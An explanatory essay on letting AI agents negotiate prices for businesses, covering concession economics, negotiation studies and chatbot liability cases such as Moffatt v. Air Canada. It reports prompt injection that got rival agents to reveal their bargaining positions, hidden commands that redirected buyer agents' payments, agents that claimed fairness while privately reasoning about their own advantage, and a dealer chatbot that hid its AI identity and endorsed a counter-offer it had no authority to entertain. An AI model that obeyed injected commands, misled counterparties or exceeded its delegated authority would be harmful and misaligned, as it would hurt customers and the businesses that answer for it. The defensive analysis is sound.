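In an invented example, a dealer buys a used car for $18,500 and lists it at $20,000. Each side has a reservation price, the worst price at which it would still agree to a deal. The dealer's is $18,500 here, though in practice it could be higher if another buyer is likely to turn up tomorrow, or lower if the car has been on the lot for months. One customer's reservation price is $20,400.

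If S is the seller's reservation price, B is the buyer's and p is the price they agree on, the seller gains p − S and the buyer gains B − p. Together they gain

(p − S) + (B − p) = **B − S**.

Any price between $18,500 and $20,400 leaves both sides better off than no deal, and their combined gain is $1,900 whatever the price. Bargaining over price alone only decides how they divide that gain.

If the agent sells the car for $19,400, the dealer's records show a $900 profit, but not whether the $600 discount won the sale or went to someone who would have paid full price. Reading the conversation doesn't settle this either, because a customer who claims to have only $19,400 may be bluffing. The dealer therefore can't count the agent's errors deal by deal, so it lacks the error rate needed to apply the rule that produced a refund cap.

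The dealer can compare groups of customers instead. A large online shop could let its agent bargain with a random half of its customers, charge the other half the listed price, and compare the profits. But a dealer who sells only 40 cars a month would need a long time to get a clear result, and customers might learn new tactics in the meantime.

### Why a price floor is hard to protect

A refund cap remains mostly effective when customers know about it, because the shop also checks that the refund is due. But a price floor, the lowest price an agent may accept, has to stay secret, because a customer who knows the dealer will take $19,400 has no reason to pay more.

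Language models can be bad at keeping such secrets. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which 253 participants wrote instructions for AI agents that bargained in pairs over a chair, a tenancy and a job offer. The agent that claimed the most value for itself used prompt injection, putting commands in its messages that got the other agents to reveal their bargaining positions. It then pushed back whenever another agent proposed something worse than the position it had revealed.

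All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and newer models may resist such commands better. With any model, a dealer can leave the price floor out of the instructions and keep it in a tool that only accepts or rejects each offer, so the model can't reveal the floor because it doesn't have it.

Customers can still find the floor by trial and error. If the floor is $19,400, a customer who starts at $18,500 and goes up by $100 each time will succeed on the tenth offer and pay exactly the floor. Limiting each customer to one or two offers makes this riskier, because an offer that is too low wastes their chance of a discount. The tool has to keep a record of those offers across conversations, or the customer can start over in a new chat.

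Customers can also exploit an inconsistent agent by starting new chats. If its discounts vary randomly between $0 and $600, a customer who tries once gets $300 on average, while one who tries five times and takes the best offer gets $500 on average. The agent's average discount in a test would therefore understate what persistent customers get. The company could prevent this by saving the agent's first offer for each customer and car and repeating it in later chats.

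Customers have a strong motive to bargain, since saving $600 with ten minutes of typing is equivalent to earning $3,600 an hour. Unlike lying to get a refund, pushing for a lower price is normal, honest behaviour, so a company has no fraud to flag. As with refunds, customers can also share successful tactics, and a phrase that works on the agent once may work for every car the dealer sells.

### What a $600 concession costs

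If the agent gives $600 off to anyone who bargains, each discount takes 40% of the dealer's $1,500 margin. If 30% of buyers bargain, the average cost is $180 per car sold. Many people dislike haggling with a salesperson, which probably keeps that share low. Asking a chatbot takes little effort or courage, so many more people might do it. If every buyer asks, the average cost rises to $600 per car.

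A floor of $19,400 in the software doesn't prevent this. It limits the loss on any one car, so the agent can't sell one for $1, but the agent could still sell every car for exactly $19,400 without breaking a rule.

Discounts can still be worth giving if they win enough sales. Let m be the margin at full price, c the concession, and q the share of customers receiving it who would otherwise have left. Each customer who would have left brings in m − c, and each of the others costs the dealer c. The discount pays when q(m − c) > (1 − q)c, which simplifies to

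**q > c ÷ m**.

For the car, c ÷ m is $600 ÷ $1,500, or 40%, so more than 40% of the customers who get the discount must be ones who would have left without it. Suppose 100 customers want a car like this one, and 15 of them will leave unless they get $600 off.

| Policy | Cars sold | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| $20,000 for everyone | 85 | $127,500 |
| $600 off for 30 people who bargain, including those 15 | 100 | $132,000 |
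| $600 off for everyone, because everyone asks | 100 | $90,000 |

The discount adds $4,500 to profit when 30 people ask for it but reduces profit by $37,500 when all 100 do. The other 70 would have paid the full price, so q falls from 50% to 15%.

A good salesperson tries to give discounts only to people who would otherwise leave. An agent could try to do the same, but customers who want a discount would learn to say they are about to leave. The dealer could also cap its total monthly discounts. That would limit the average cost, but someone who asks on the 3rd might get $600 off while someone who asks on the 25th gets nothing.

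### Whether current models still concede too much

The best recent evidence comes from *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026), a study of 9,840 negotiations between language models. In each one, a seller makes goods for $30 a unit and a buyer resells them for $60. The buyer knows whether to expect demand of about 80 units or about 40, while the seller knows only that the two are equally likely. The buyer and seller take turns proposing a quantity and a total payment, for up to ten rounds. If they don't reach a deal, both get nothing.

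Both sides had instructions to reject any deal that would lose them money, but no code enforced this. Liang and Xu left out the approval steps, cost checks and human sign-off that companies normally add, because they wanted to measure the models themselves. The table covers 2,160 negotiations, each between two copies of the same model.

| Models | Share of the possible joint gain achieved | Deals in which one side accepted a loss |
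|---|---|---|
| Flagship (GPT-5.2, Gemini-3-Pro, Qwen3-Max) | 98.9% | 0.0% |
| Mid-tier (GPT-5-mini, Gemini-3-Flash, Qwen3-32B) | 96.4% | 0.6% |
| Baseline (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash, Qwen2.5-14B) | 91.0% | 19.2% |

Most of the loss-making deals came from GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, the only two models in the test that don't reason before answering. In 79% of the loss-making deals, the buyer agreed to pay more than it could expect to earn from the goods. Ordinary code could have caught these mistakes with a simple calculation. Companies that use older or cheaper models therefore need such a check most.

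Avoiding a loss is a low standard, however, because a seller's agent can stay above cost in every deal and still give the buyer most of the joint gain. The next table shows how much of that gain each flagship kept as the seller.

| Seller's model | Share kept against a copy of itself | Share kept against the other two flagships |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 62.1% | 43.3% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 46.1% | 47.9% |
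| Qwen3-Max | 8.6% | 27.3% |

If the dealer's agent kept 27.3% of the $1,900 in the car example, it would sell the car for about $19,020. At 8.6%, the price would be about $18,660. Neither sale would trigger an alarm set at the dealer's cost.

The models also tended to split the gain more evenly than theory predicts. When delay hurt the buyer much more than the seller, the buyer's share of the gain was about 13% in the theoretical benchmark but 40.2% with the models. This tendency could lose money for a dealer who owns the only car of its kind in the city and benefit one who is desperate to sell.

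Liang and Xu suggest that companies adjust how patient they tell their agent to be. In their experiment, the conditions they varied explained only about 15% of the variation in the buyer's share, and patience accounted for 90% of that explained part. Each agent also knew how patient the other was. A shopper wouldn't know this about a chatbot and might not believe it if it claimed to be in no hurry.

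These models were bargaining with other models, not with people trying to trick them. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) comes closer to that situation. Claude ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office, setting prices and managing stock. In the first phase, employees talked it into selling them tungsten cubes at a substantial loss.

For the second phase, Anthropic switched to newer models and gave the agent better tools, including one that showed what it had paid for each item. It also added a second agent as "CEO" to approve financial decisions. Discounts then fell by about 80%, and the number of free items halved. But the CEO agent approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. The CEO agent also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, which cost the shop the entire sale. A company that limits only discounts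 can therefore lose the money in other ways, so a limit should cover every kind of concession.

Anthropic thinks the CEO agent may have made things worse, and points out that it ran on the same underlying model as the shopkeeper. Fixed procedures helped more, such as requiring the shopkeeper to research costs and delivery times before quoting a price. It is hard to tell how much each change contributed, because Anthropic made several at once and employees were also getting tired of pressing for deals. When Wall Street Journal reporters took over as testers, they found new ways to get free goods.

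The leading models in Liang and Xu's experiment therefore seem unlikely to sell below a known cost in an honest negotiation, but some still give away much of the profit. A shop would most need to know how well a 2026 flagship model resists persistent human customers, and neither experiment measures that.

Conceding is sometimes the better choice, though. In the negotiation competition, agents told to be warm and friendly reached more deals but claimed less value in each one than dominant agents did. The published version covers more than 180,000 negotiations, and Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* reports that aggressive agents were more likely to end without an agreement. For example, a friendly agent that closed 60 out of 100 sales with a $900 margin on each would earn $54,000, while a tougher one that closed 40 with a $1,200 margin would earn $48,000.

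A company could also have other software choose the price and use the language model only to word the offer. *Strategic tradeoffs between humans and AI in multi-agent bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared people, language models and programs that use Bayesian statistics. The Bayesian programs gained the most, but the other players often rejected their aggressive proposals. A shop that tried this would have to track the customers it lost as well as the prices it got.

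### When the agent bargains better than the customer

An agent that never gives in can also be a problem, because a company may not want to take as much from its customers as it can. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) shows how hard it can be for the losing side to notice that it is losing. Anthropic set up a marketplace in which Claude agents bought and sold 69 employees' belongings. The employees gave the agents instructions in a short interview, and the agents then negotiated without further help. In the market whose deals the employees carried out, the agents agreed on 186 trades worth just over $4,000 in total.

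Anthropic also ran three simulated versions of the market. In two of them, it randomly gave some people Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more on average as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. These differences are large because the median price was only $12. In one case, Haiku sold a broken folding bike for $38, while Opus sold the same bike to the same buyer for $65.

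People rated the two models' deals as almost equally fair, with averages of 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale where 4 is neutral. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred what they got with Haiku. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively did not significantly change the prices it got once Anthropic accounted for higher asking prices. The participants were volunteers trading with colleagues, so they may have cared less about a few dollars than ordinary customers would.

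A shopper bargaining with a company's agent could be at a similar disadvantage without realising it. Customers who don't notice a bad deal won't complain, so the company would have to compare what different people paid for the same product to find the problem.

Honesty is another concern. Liang and Xu used a language model to compare the agents' messages with their private reasoning, and found that agents sometimes appealed to fairness while reasoning about their own advantage. Human negotiators do this too, but a company's agent could do it in thousands of conversations a day. A dealer could prevent some of the harm by requiring a tool to confirm claims such as "another buyer is coming this afternoon" before the agent makes them.

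A public list price also protects the customer. If the dealer advertises the car at $20,000 and sticks to it, the agent can't charge $20,400 even if it works out that the customer would pay that much. Without a public price, anything the customer reveals could raise the quote. Customers often have good reasons to share this information. At Cars24, an AI agent asks buyers about their budget, family size and commute so that it can recommend a car, according to OpenAI. If an agent like this could also set the price, buyers would be wise to keep their budget secret.

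### Cars24 and fairness between buyers

Cars24 doesn't bargain with buyers. Cars24 (2025) says in an article for customers that the price of the cars it owns is the same for everyone. Calling a human employee wouldn't get the buyer a lower price either, so this isn't a restriction on AI.

Cars24 (2026) explains the policy by claiming that it compares each car with similar local listings and sets a competitive price from the start, so there is "no padded number to negotiate down from". It also argues that haggling leaves buyers dissatisfied, because those who get a discount wonder whether they could have got a larger one, and those who don't may feel cheated.

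The strongest reason to hold back price bargaining is fairness. More than 70% of Cars24's buyers are buying their first car, while the company has handled over a million transactions. Cars24 argues that even among experienced buyers, haggling lets people who are comfortable arguing pay less than others for the same car.

In the invented car example, the list price is $20,000 and the 30% of buyers who bargain get $600 off, so the dealer receives an average of $19,820. If it charged everyone $19,820 and the same people bought cars, it would earn just as much. The 30% who bargain would each pay $420 more, and the 70% who don't would each save the $180 that, under haggling, goes toward the others' discounts.

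An AI agent might not make this worse, since someone who would never argue with a salesperson might be happy to ask a chatbot for a lower price. But if everyone asks and gets the same $600 discount, the dealer has a fixed price of $19,400 and could just advertise that. If discounts still vary, they may depend on who has read about the latest trick for getting one, which is no fairer than rewarding confidence.

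A fixed price has drawbacks too. The 15 customers who will leave without a discount don't get a car, and the dealer loses the $900 it could have made on each sale. Haggling can help a buyer with little money as well as one who enjoys an argument, but the agent can't easily tell them apart.

Cars24's claim about padded prices is also weaker than its fairness argument. A price can match the market and still include a profit, so Cars24 could presumably accept less for many of its cars. Its main evidence that its prices are right is that its cars sell quickly, but it gives no figures. It does invite buyers to compare each car with at least three other sources, which is a better test than taking its word.

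OpenAI's account of Cars24 gives no reason for the pricing policy and doesn't mention bargaining. The agents recommend cars, book test drives, help with financing and follow up afterwards. On the selling side, they contact people who stopped responding and bring them back when Cars24 can meet the price they want. That requires the agent to discuss price, but OpenAI doesn't describe it making offers or counter-offers. Cars24 therefore shows that a company can automate most of a sale without letting agents make any decisions about price.

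### Where companies do let agents bargain

Companies have most clearly let AI bargain for them when they are the buyer. In 2022, Walmart began using Pactum's software to renegotiate supplier contracts that its staff could not have handled one by one, according to Vaccaro and colleagues. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* reports that the shipping company Maersk and the telecoms company Vodafone also use AI negotiators at scale, and that the terms they agree are binding.

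Bargaining with suppliers is easier for an AI agent than bargaining with shoppers, for several reasons. Walmart would otherwise not negotiate many of its contracts with small suppliers, so even a mediocre agent can be an improvement. Walmart knows who its suppliers are, and a supplier can't open a new account to try again. A supplier that tricks the agent also risks losing a valuable customer.

Supply contracts also cover terms other than price, so both sides can gain by trading one term for another. Suppose being paid 30 days sooner is worth $800 to a supplier and costs the retailer $300. If the supplier lowers its price by $500 in return, the supplier gains $300 and the retailer gains $200. An agent that finds such trades creates value even if it isn't a tough negotiator. A shopper haggling over one car has fewer such opportunities, although a dealer could offer winter tyres that are worth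 more to the buyer than they cost the dealer.

Liang and Xu note that FishBargain negotiates for individual sellers on Xianyu, a Chinese marketplace for second-hand goods. Buyers of second-hand goods often expect to haggle, and without the system the seller would have to answer their messages personally. Someone selling one old phone also has little to lose, because a bad deal costs them only part of its value. The platform has more reason to worry, because a trick that works on the agent would work against every seller who uses it.

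A shop can also let an agent bargain with its customers, as Nibble's chatbot does. This is easier to justify for products with large margins. If a shop sells a $50 lamp that costs it $20, a $5 discount takes only a sixth of the margin. By the earlier rule, the discount is profitable if more than about 17% of the people who get it would otherwise have left, compared with 40% for the car. The haggling may also attract attention, and shoppers may enjoy winning $5 off a lamp more than seeing the same discount on a label. But if every customer comes to expect the discount, the shop has in effect lowered its price to $45.

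Retention offers are a more limited form of bargaining. A subscription company could give its agent a fixed list of offers for customers who want to cancel, such as $5 off per month for six months or a free month. The agent chooses an offer, but code sets the amount and checks that the customer hasn't had one in the past year. Because these customers have already asked to cancel, q is likely to be higher than among shoppers in general. If the company makes $120 from a subscriber over six months, a $30 discount pays when at least a quarter of the people who get it would otherwise have left, ignoring later profit.

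Customers can learn to cancel just to get the offer, so q won't necessarily stay high. The company can test this by occasionally withholding the offer from a random group and counting how many of them leave. The company still has to let people cancel easily, and an agent that keeps making new offers to stop them is too persistent.

### When the customer sends an agent

A customer may also use an AI agent to bargain. The agent could ask ten dealers for their best price, sparing the customer the time and awkwardness of asking. This would move the dealer in the example closer to the case in which everyone asks and the average concession is $600.

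Current agents may not shop as thoroughly as that. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated markets with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, using agents on both sides. Each customer's agent had to find the restaurant or contractor that met all the customer's requirements at the lowest price. Most models contacted only a few businesses, even when they had many to choose from. When agents received 100 search results instead of three, customers' total gain fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, the least affected model, and by 44% with GPT-5 at a minimal reasoning setting.

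The buyers' agents also tended to accept the first offer, choosing it 60–100% of the time depending on the model and the market. Bansal and colleagues argue that businesses would therefore gain more by answering quickly than by improving their prices. This may overstate the problem. Their related test of search rankings used three identical businesses, and if these offers were just as similar, the customer lost nothing by taking the first one. Newer models may also compare offers more carefully.

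A seller could try to manipulate buyers' agents. In the same simulation, some businesses put fake awards, invented reviews or hidden commands in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, but several other models, including GPT-4o, were vulnerable, and the hidden commands often redirected all of their payments to the dishonest business. A buyer's agent would also lose most of its bargaining power if the dealer's agent got it to reveal that its owner would pay $20,400.

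An honest seller could instead limit how many offers each customer can make through agents. To enforce the limit, the seller has to know when several agents are working for the same person. Working with more than 60 organisations, including Mastercard and PayPal, Google has developed a payment system that uses digitally signed approvals for purchases by agents. A seller might use similar signatures to link each offer to a verified customer.

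A seller's simplest response is to stop bargaining and publish the lowest price it would accept. If buyers' agents can reliably get $600 off a $20,000 car, the dealer may as well advertise it at $19,400. But the dealer could also raise the list price to $20,600 and let the agents negotiate it down to $20,000. Buyers with an agent would then pay the old list price, while buyers who had no agent and didn't ask for a discount would pay $600 more.

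## Who answers for what an agent says or does

If a dealer's agent offers $1,000 too much for a used car, the dealer generally can't escape responsibility by blaming the software. But a company responsible for a statement doesn't always have to honor it. What it owes depends on what the agent said, what the customer did next, and whether the customer knew something was wrong.

### The legal routes

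Suppose a shop's agent mistakenly offers a $1,000 sofa for $700. A customer agrees and rents a van for $80 to collect it, but the shop then refuses to sell at that price. Details vary by country, but in common-law systems, such as England, Canada and most of the US, the customer could try several kinds of claim.

Under contract law, the customer would argue that the shop made an offer and she accepted it. She first has to show that the agent's words count as the shop's. With a human salesperson, she could rely on apparent authority, which binds the shop if it allowed the salesperson to appear authorised. A court might not need that rule for software, because it could treat the message as the shop's own. If she wins, she can usually claim what the deal was worth to her, which is $300 if the agent agreed to sell her a sofa for $700 and the same sofa costs $1,000 elsewhere.

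The shop could plead unilateral mistake, meaning that only one side was wrong about the terms. This defence generally works only if the customer knew about the mistake, or in some places should have known. A price of $700 looks like an ordinary sale, so the shop would probably fail. The Chevrolet dealer whose chatbot agreed to sell a car for $1 would have had a much better chance. The defence therefore does little to protect a company from discounts that are too generous but still believable.

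Negligent misstatement, which Canadian lawyers call negligent misrepresentation, covers loss from relying on information that a company gave carelessly. If the customer spent the $80 on the van because she believed the agent, she could claim that money even without a contract.

Consumer-protection law bans companies from misleading customers, and a regulator can enforce it even if no customer sues. This is important when a small error affects many people, since few customers would go to court over $10.

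| Legal route | Claim it fits best | What the customer can usually get |
|---|---|---|
| Contract, with apparent authority | The agent made a definite offer and the customer accepted | The deal, or what the deal was worth |
| Unilateral mistake | The price was so wrong that the customer must have noticed | Nothing, because this is the company's defence |
| Negligent misstatement | Wrong information led the customer to spend money | The loss from relying on it |
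| Consumer-protection law | The agent misled customers about prices or rights | Compensation in some cases, while the company may also face a fine |

Mondaq's *Your Chatbot Does Not Need Authority To Create An Obligation* points out that a chatbot's statement may mislead a customer even if it doesn't change the contract. Whether the customer was reasonable to believe the statement depends partly on where the company put the chatbot. A customer has more reason to trust an answer about her own account, given after she has logged in, than a general answer on a public page.

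A company can also get into trouble over what customers tell its agent. If a customer types "I didn't make this payment", the message may start a legal process with a deadline. If the agent replies sympathetically but doesn't pass the dispute on, the company could miss that deadline, even if everything in the reply was true.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known decision about what a chatbot said is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, reduced fares for people travelling because of a death in the family.

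The chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But its answer linked to a page where the rule was that Air Canada did not accept applications after the trip. Moffatt booked flights there and back at the ordinary price and applied for the reduction on 17 November. In February 2023, an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the two sides couldn't agree on a refund.

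Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to imply that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". That phrase is his summary, though people often quote it as the airline's own argument.

Rivers called it "a remarkable submission". In his view, the chatbot was just part of the website, and Air Canada was responsible for everything on it, whether a customer read it on a static page or in a chat. He didn't need to decide whether software can be an agent in the legal sense, and he didn't rely on apparent authority.

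Moffatt still had to prove negligent misrepresentation. The Civil Resolution Tribunal found that Air Canada owed its customer a duty of care and hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The chatbot had linked to the correct page, but this didn't help Air Canada's defence because the airline couldn't explain why customers should check one part of its website against another. The tribunal also accepted that Moffatt had relied on the chatbot and wouldn't have flown at the last minute at full price. Without that reliance, the claim would probably have failed, for example if Moffatt had bought both tickets before asking the chatbot anything.

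Air Canada relied on the terms of its tariff but never gave the tribunal a copy, and it provided no information about what kind of chatbot it used. An airline that produced its contract and test records might do better, so the decision doesn't establish that a company always loses when its chatbot is wrong.

Moffatt had asked for C$880, the difference between the price paid and two fares of C$380. Rivers added taxes and airport charges to the reduced fares and awarded C$650.88 in damages. With C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in fees, Air Canada had to pay C$812.02. The decision seems to contain two addition errors of C$10 each, both in the airline's favour. Its figures give damages of C$670.88.

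The decision carries little weight as precedent. The tribunal hears small claims of up to C$5,000 (Lerners, *It was my chatbot not me*), and its ruling is not a court decision (Business Law Today). Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, calls the ruling an incremental development because earlier law had dealt with automated tools that followed a fixed program.

Lawyers elsewhere expect their courts to reason similarly. The Legal 500's *Deploying Chatbots, Don't Overlook The Legal Risks* (2026) predicts this for England and Wales because the ordinary law of negligence and contract already covers such cases there, although the decision isn't binding. Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha, in *AI chatbots and corporate liability*, think South African courts may follow too, but they know of no reported chatbot case there. Both predictions come from lawyers who advise companies on such risks, but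 the reasoning is simple, so they are probably right about the general principle.

The chatbot in *Moffatt* described a policy incorrectly. It didn't negotiate a fare or accept an offer, so the decision is weak evidence about whether a price an agent agrees to is binding.

### BMW Toronto

In June 2026, CBC News reported on a dispute over an agreed price involving a chatbot called Quinn. Zack Giacomelli had bought a used 2021 BMW X3 from BMW Toronto in 2023. When the car developed serious problems, he asked whether the dealer would buy it back.

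An AI chatbot, "Quinn from BMW Toronto", texted a car owner an offer to buy back his car for C$27,162.79, exactly what he still owed on his loan. He asked for C$28,500, according to Jalopnik's *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer*, or C$28,000, according to The Autopian's *BMW Dealership Honors Terrible Deal Made By Its AI Chatbot*. Quinn replied that the amount sounded reasonable and that "the team" would consider it, then suggested he come in to "lock in today at 3:30".

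A salesperson soon phoned to withdraw the offer, saying that Quinn was an AI chatbot and had made a mistake. The dealer was willing to pay only C$20,000. Giacomelli hadn't known he was dealing with software, and Quinn never identified itself as AI, according to Carscoops' *A BMW Dealership Let An AI Make Offers, It Cost Them $7,000*. The dealer reinstated the C$27,162.79 offer after CBC contacted it, and Giacomelli accepted.

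Jalopnik and The Autopian cite the Moffatt case to argue that Canadian law favored Giacomelli. He may well have had a claim, but the reasoning in that case doesn't fit his situation well. Moffatt had paid for two flights before learning the truth, whereas Giacomelli learned it soon after the offer, while he still had his car, and may have lost nothing by believing Quinn.

His better argument would have been in contract law. The dealer gave Quinn a human name and let it send texts and make appointments on the dealer's behalf, which is good evidence of apparent authority. It would have been harder to establish that he accepted the offer. Under the usual rule, a counter-offer rejects the original offer, so he may have ended the offer of C$27,162.79 by asking for more. The Miami Herald reports that he accepted it, but a court would have had to read the texts closely to decide.

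The dealer could also have claimed a unilateral mistake, but it would have had to show that Giacomelli knew, or should have known, that the offer was a mistake. An offer that matched the loan balance to the cent might have looked odd. But a dealer could sensibly choose that figure so that the customer could clear the loan, and C$27,000 isn't an absurd price in the way that $1 is.

No court ruled on the case. It shows how a dealer responded when a reporter called, and BMW Toronto may have cared more about the publicity than the law. Honouring the offer cost the dealer about C$7,163 more than it had meant to pay. If Quinn saved C$20 of staff time on each offer, one such error in every 358 offers would cancel the saving.

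Sales manager Scott Shadbolt told CBC that Quinn was programmed only to pass on offers that people had produced, never to negotiate contracts independently. He said an employee's miscommunication led Quinn to treat the loan balance as the dealer's offer. He also said that only employees will present buyback offers from now on, and that the dealer will make sure customers know when they are talking to AI.

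That solves only part of the problem. If an employee's mistake caused the wrong offer, another employee could read the same wrong number to the next customer. The dealer could reduce this risk by storing approved offers in a separate field and having the software quote only from it. Quinn's reply to the counter-offer is also a warning. The dealer never meant the chatbot to negotiate, but it told a customer that a higher price sounded reasonable.

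In Canadian Auto Dealer's *It's okay to stub your toe* (2026), editor Todd Phillips recommends letting AI answer routine questions and book appointments with little oversight, but requiring a person to approve binding purchase offers. He recommends this because of the size of a possible loss, and doesn't claim that the law forbids chatbots from making offers. He also reminds dealers that their own staff often overpay for cars. Many companies already do something similar to what he advises.

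### What regulators expect

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law, published the guidance *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* on 9 March 2026. The guidance tells businesses that they are responsible for what an AI agent does just as they are for what an employee does, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. A business that breaks consumer law may have to compensate customers and can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

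The guidance isn't legally binding, as RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* explains, but it indicates what the CMA will look for when it enforces the law. The CMA wants businesses to do four things:

- tell customers that they are dealing with AI if this might affect their decisions;
- train and test the agent so that it respects customers' legal rights and contract terms;
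- monitor its results, with people checking that its decisions are correct;
- fix problems quickly, especially if the agent deals with many people or with vulnerable customers.

In one of the CMA's examples, an agent handling refunds has to take into account a customer's rights when goods are faulty, her rights when she changes her mind, and any longer return period the shop promised. Someone with suitable experience should regularly review its conversations and check that it applied the right time limits and amounts. The guidance also calls for "a human in the loop", which could mean approving every refund, but the example describes regular review. A shop could therefore let its agent pay small refunds without approval and have a person check a sample each week.

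As with insurance claims, wrongly refusing a refund can have worse consequences than wrongly paying one. If the agent tells a customer she can't return a faulty kettle when the law lets her, the shop may have broken the law. A shop that makes its agent stricter to prevent refund fraud therefore risks a fine.

Australia's regulator takes a similar position. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission's *Recent developments in artificial intelligence* (2025) warns that chatbots may not consistently give accurate information about consumer guarantees, the rights buyers have when goods or services fall short. It tells businesses to make sure their chatbots' answers don't conflict with their duties under the Australian Consumer Law. It also cites a Treasury review that found no evidence that existing ways of attributing liability to companies are unsuitable for AI. The Treasury's *Review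 confirms consumer law protects Australians in the age of artificial intelligence* (2025), published when the review came out, promised only a handful of minor changes to make the rules clearer.

The ACCC repeated its position before the November 2026 Black Friday sales. According to ChannelNews' *ACCC Warns Shoppers Over AI-Powered Purchases During Black Friday Sales*, it reminded retailers that they remain responsible for their chatbots and stressed that customers need access to a person when an automated system can't resolve a complaint.

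A chatbot that invents facts could breach the Australian Consumer Law, according to Corrs' *AI washing and cyber washing*, which lists maximum fines for misleading statements of A$50 million, three times the benefit gained, or 30% of turnover during the breach. Leigh's *Know Your Consumer Rights This Black Friday and Cyber Monday* (2026) lists raising the maximum to A$100 million among the government's measures. A few wrong answers are unlikely to draw fines near these limits. But Lander & Rogers' *Chatbots on the front line* notes that the ACCC has already sought significant penalties from businesses that misrepresented refund rights, so refunds are a likely subject for a first chatbot case.

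New Zealand's Commerce Commission published its own guidance on 18 November 2026. It covers chatbots and automated pricing, including tools from outside suppliers, and creates no new law, according to News Wire's *Commerce Commission AI guidance for New Zealand businesses* (2026).

### Disclaimers and suppliers

A company may hope that a notice such as "AI can make mistakes" will protect it. The Australian supermarket chain Woolworths shows customers a similar warning when they open its chatbot, Olive, which has given some of them wrong prices. The University of Sydney's *Woolworths AI agent rambled about its mother* (2026) argues that the warning is hard to reconcile with the company's promotion of Olive as a trusted source of information.

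The argument is good, and Rivers's reasoning in Moffatt supports it. If customers don't have to check a chatbot's answer against another page, a general instruction to check everything may not help the company much. A specific notice is more likely to help. A customer who reads "a manager must confirm this price before we can sell" next to the figure can't easily claim they thought the deal was final. The Legal 500 lists the effect of disclaimers among the questions that courts haven't settled, along with how often a company has to test its chatbot and who bears the loss when an outside supplier provided it.

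The CMA and New Zealand's regulator both hold a business responsible for agents it bought from others, so the supplier's role seldom matters to the customer. The business may be able to recover its loss from the supplier, depending on their contract. A small shop that accepts a software company's standard terms may have little or no right to do so.

### Rules for particular actions

Some laws apply to only one kind of action. The descriptions below cover these laws as first adopted, and later amendments may have changed the details.

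US insurance law comes closest to restricting negotiation by name. States generally require a licence to sell, solicit or negotiate insurance. In the model law that many states have followed, negotiating includes discussing the benefits or terms of a particular policy with a buyer. An AI agent that advises a driver to choose a higher deductible could therefore be negotiating, even if nobody haggles over the premium. It is safer for an insurer to pass such conversations to a licensed person. Recording an accident isn't a sale, so this rule doesn't stop an AI agent from taking the first notice of loss.

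Other laws protect people from automated refusals. SB 1120, a 2024 California law, bars health insurers from letting software alone deny treatment as medically unnecessary. A doctor or another qualified professional has to make that decision. The law doesn't cover other insurance claims, such as those for car damage or theft.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that software makes alone if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company can still automate such a decision when a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person must be able to get a human to intervene and to contest the decision. An insurer's refusal to pay a €20,000 claim would probably count as significant, but refusing a €10 goodwill credit probably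 wouldn't.

New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act of 2025 permits personalised prices but requires a notice when an algorithm has used a customer's personal data to set the price. An agent that bases its offers on a shopper's purchase history would probably need to show the notice, though one that accepts any offer above the same floor for everyone might not. Shoppers who read the notice may wonder whether someone else is paying less.

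The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires suppliers of AI systems that talk with people to make sure those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. Lawmakers set this duty to apply from August 2026. A chatbot that texted European customers under a human name, as Quinn did in Toronto, would probably conflict with this rule. Telling customers at the start of the chat that they are dealing with AI would solve the problem, and the agent could still discuss the price.

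### Whether the law explains why companies hold bargaining back

Apart from licensing in fields such as insurance, the rules above let an agent bargain over price as long as the company is honest about it and accepts the consequences. Legal requirements therefore mostly don't explain why companies keep agents away from bargaining.

Companies also delegate tasks that carry legal risk. Air Canada lost a case over a chatbot that only gave information, the kind of action companies delegate most readily. The CMA gives a full example about refunds and doesn't discuss bargaining, yet companies are more willing to automate small refunds than to let an agent haggle. If fear of liability were the main reason for their caution, they would worry at least as much about an agent that explains the returns policy to thousands of customers a day as about one that haggles.

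The law still raises the cost of letting an agent bargain. When an agent makes a mistaken payment, the company loses that amount, but a mistaken offer can also lead to a dispute over whether anyone accepted it. This increases L, the average loss per error in the earlier rule for delegation. The risk of a dispute matters most for expensive goods, where a customer has enough at stake to sue or call a reporter.

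A company can avoid much of this cost by letting the agent discuss prices but leaving the final agreement to a person. The agent then has to tell the customer during the conversation that a person must approve the price. If it writes "we have a deal" while a line at the bottom of the screen makes every price subject to approval, the customer could reasonably complain that the company misled her.

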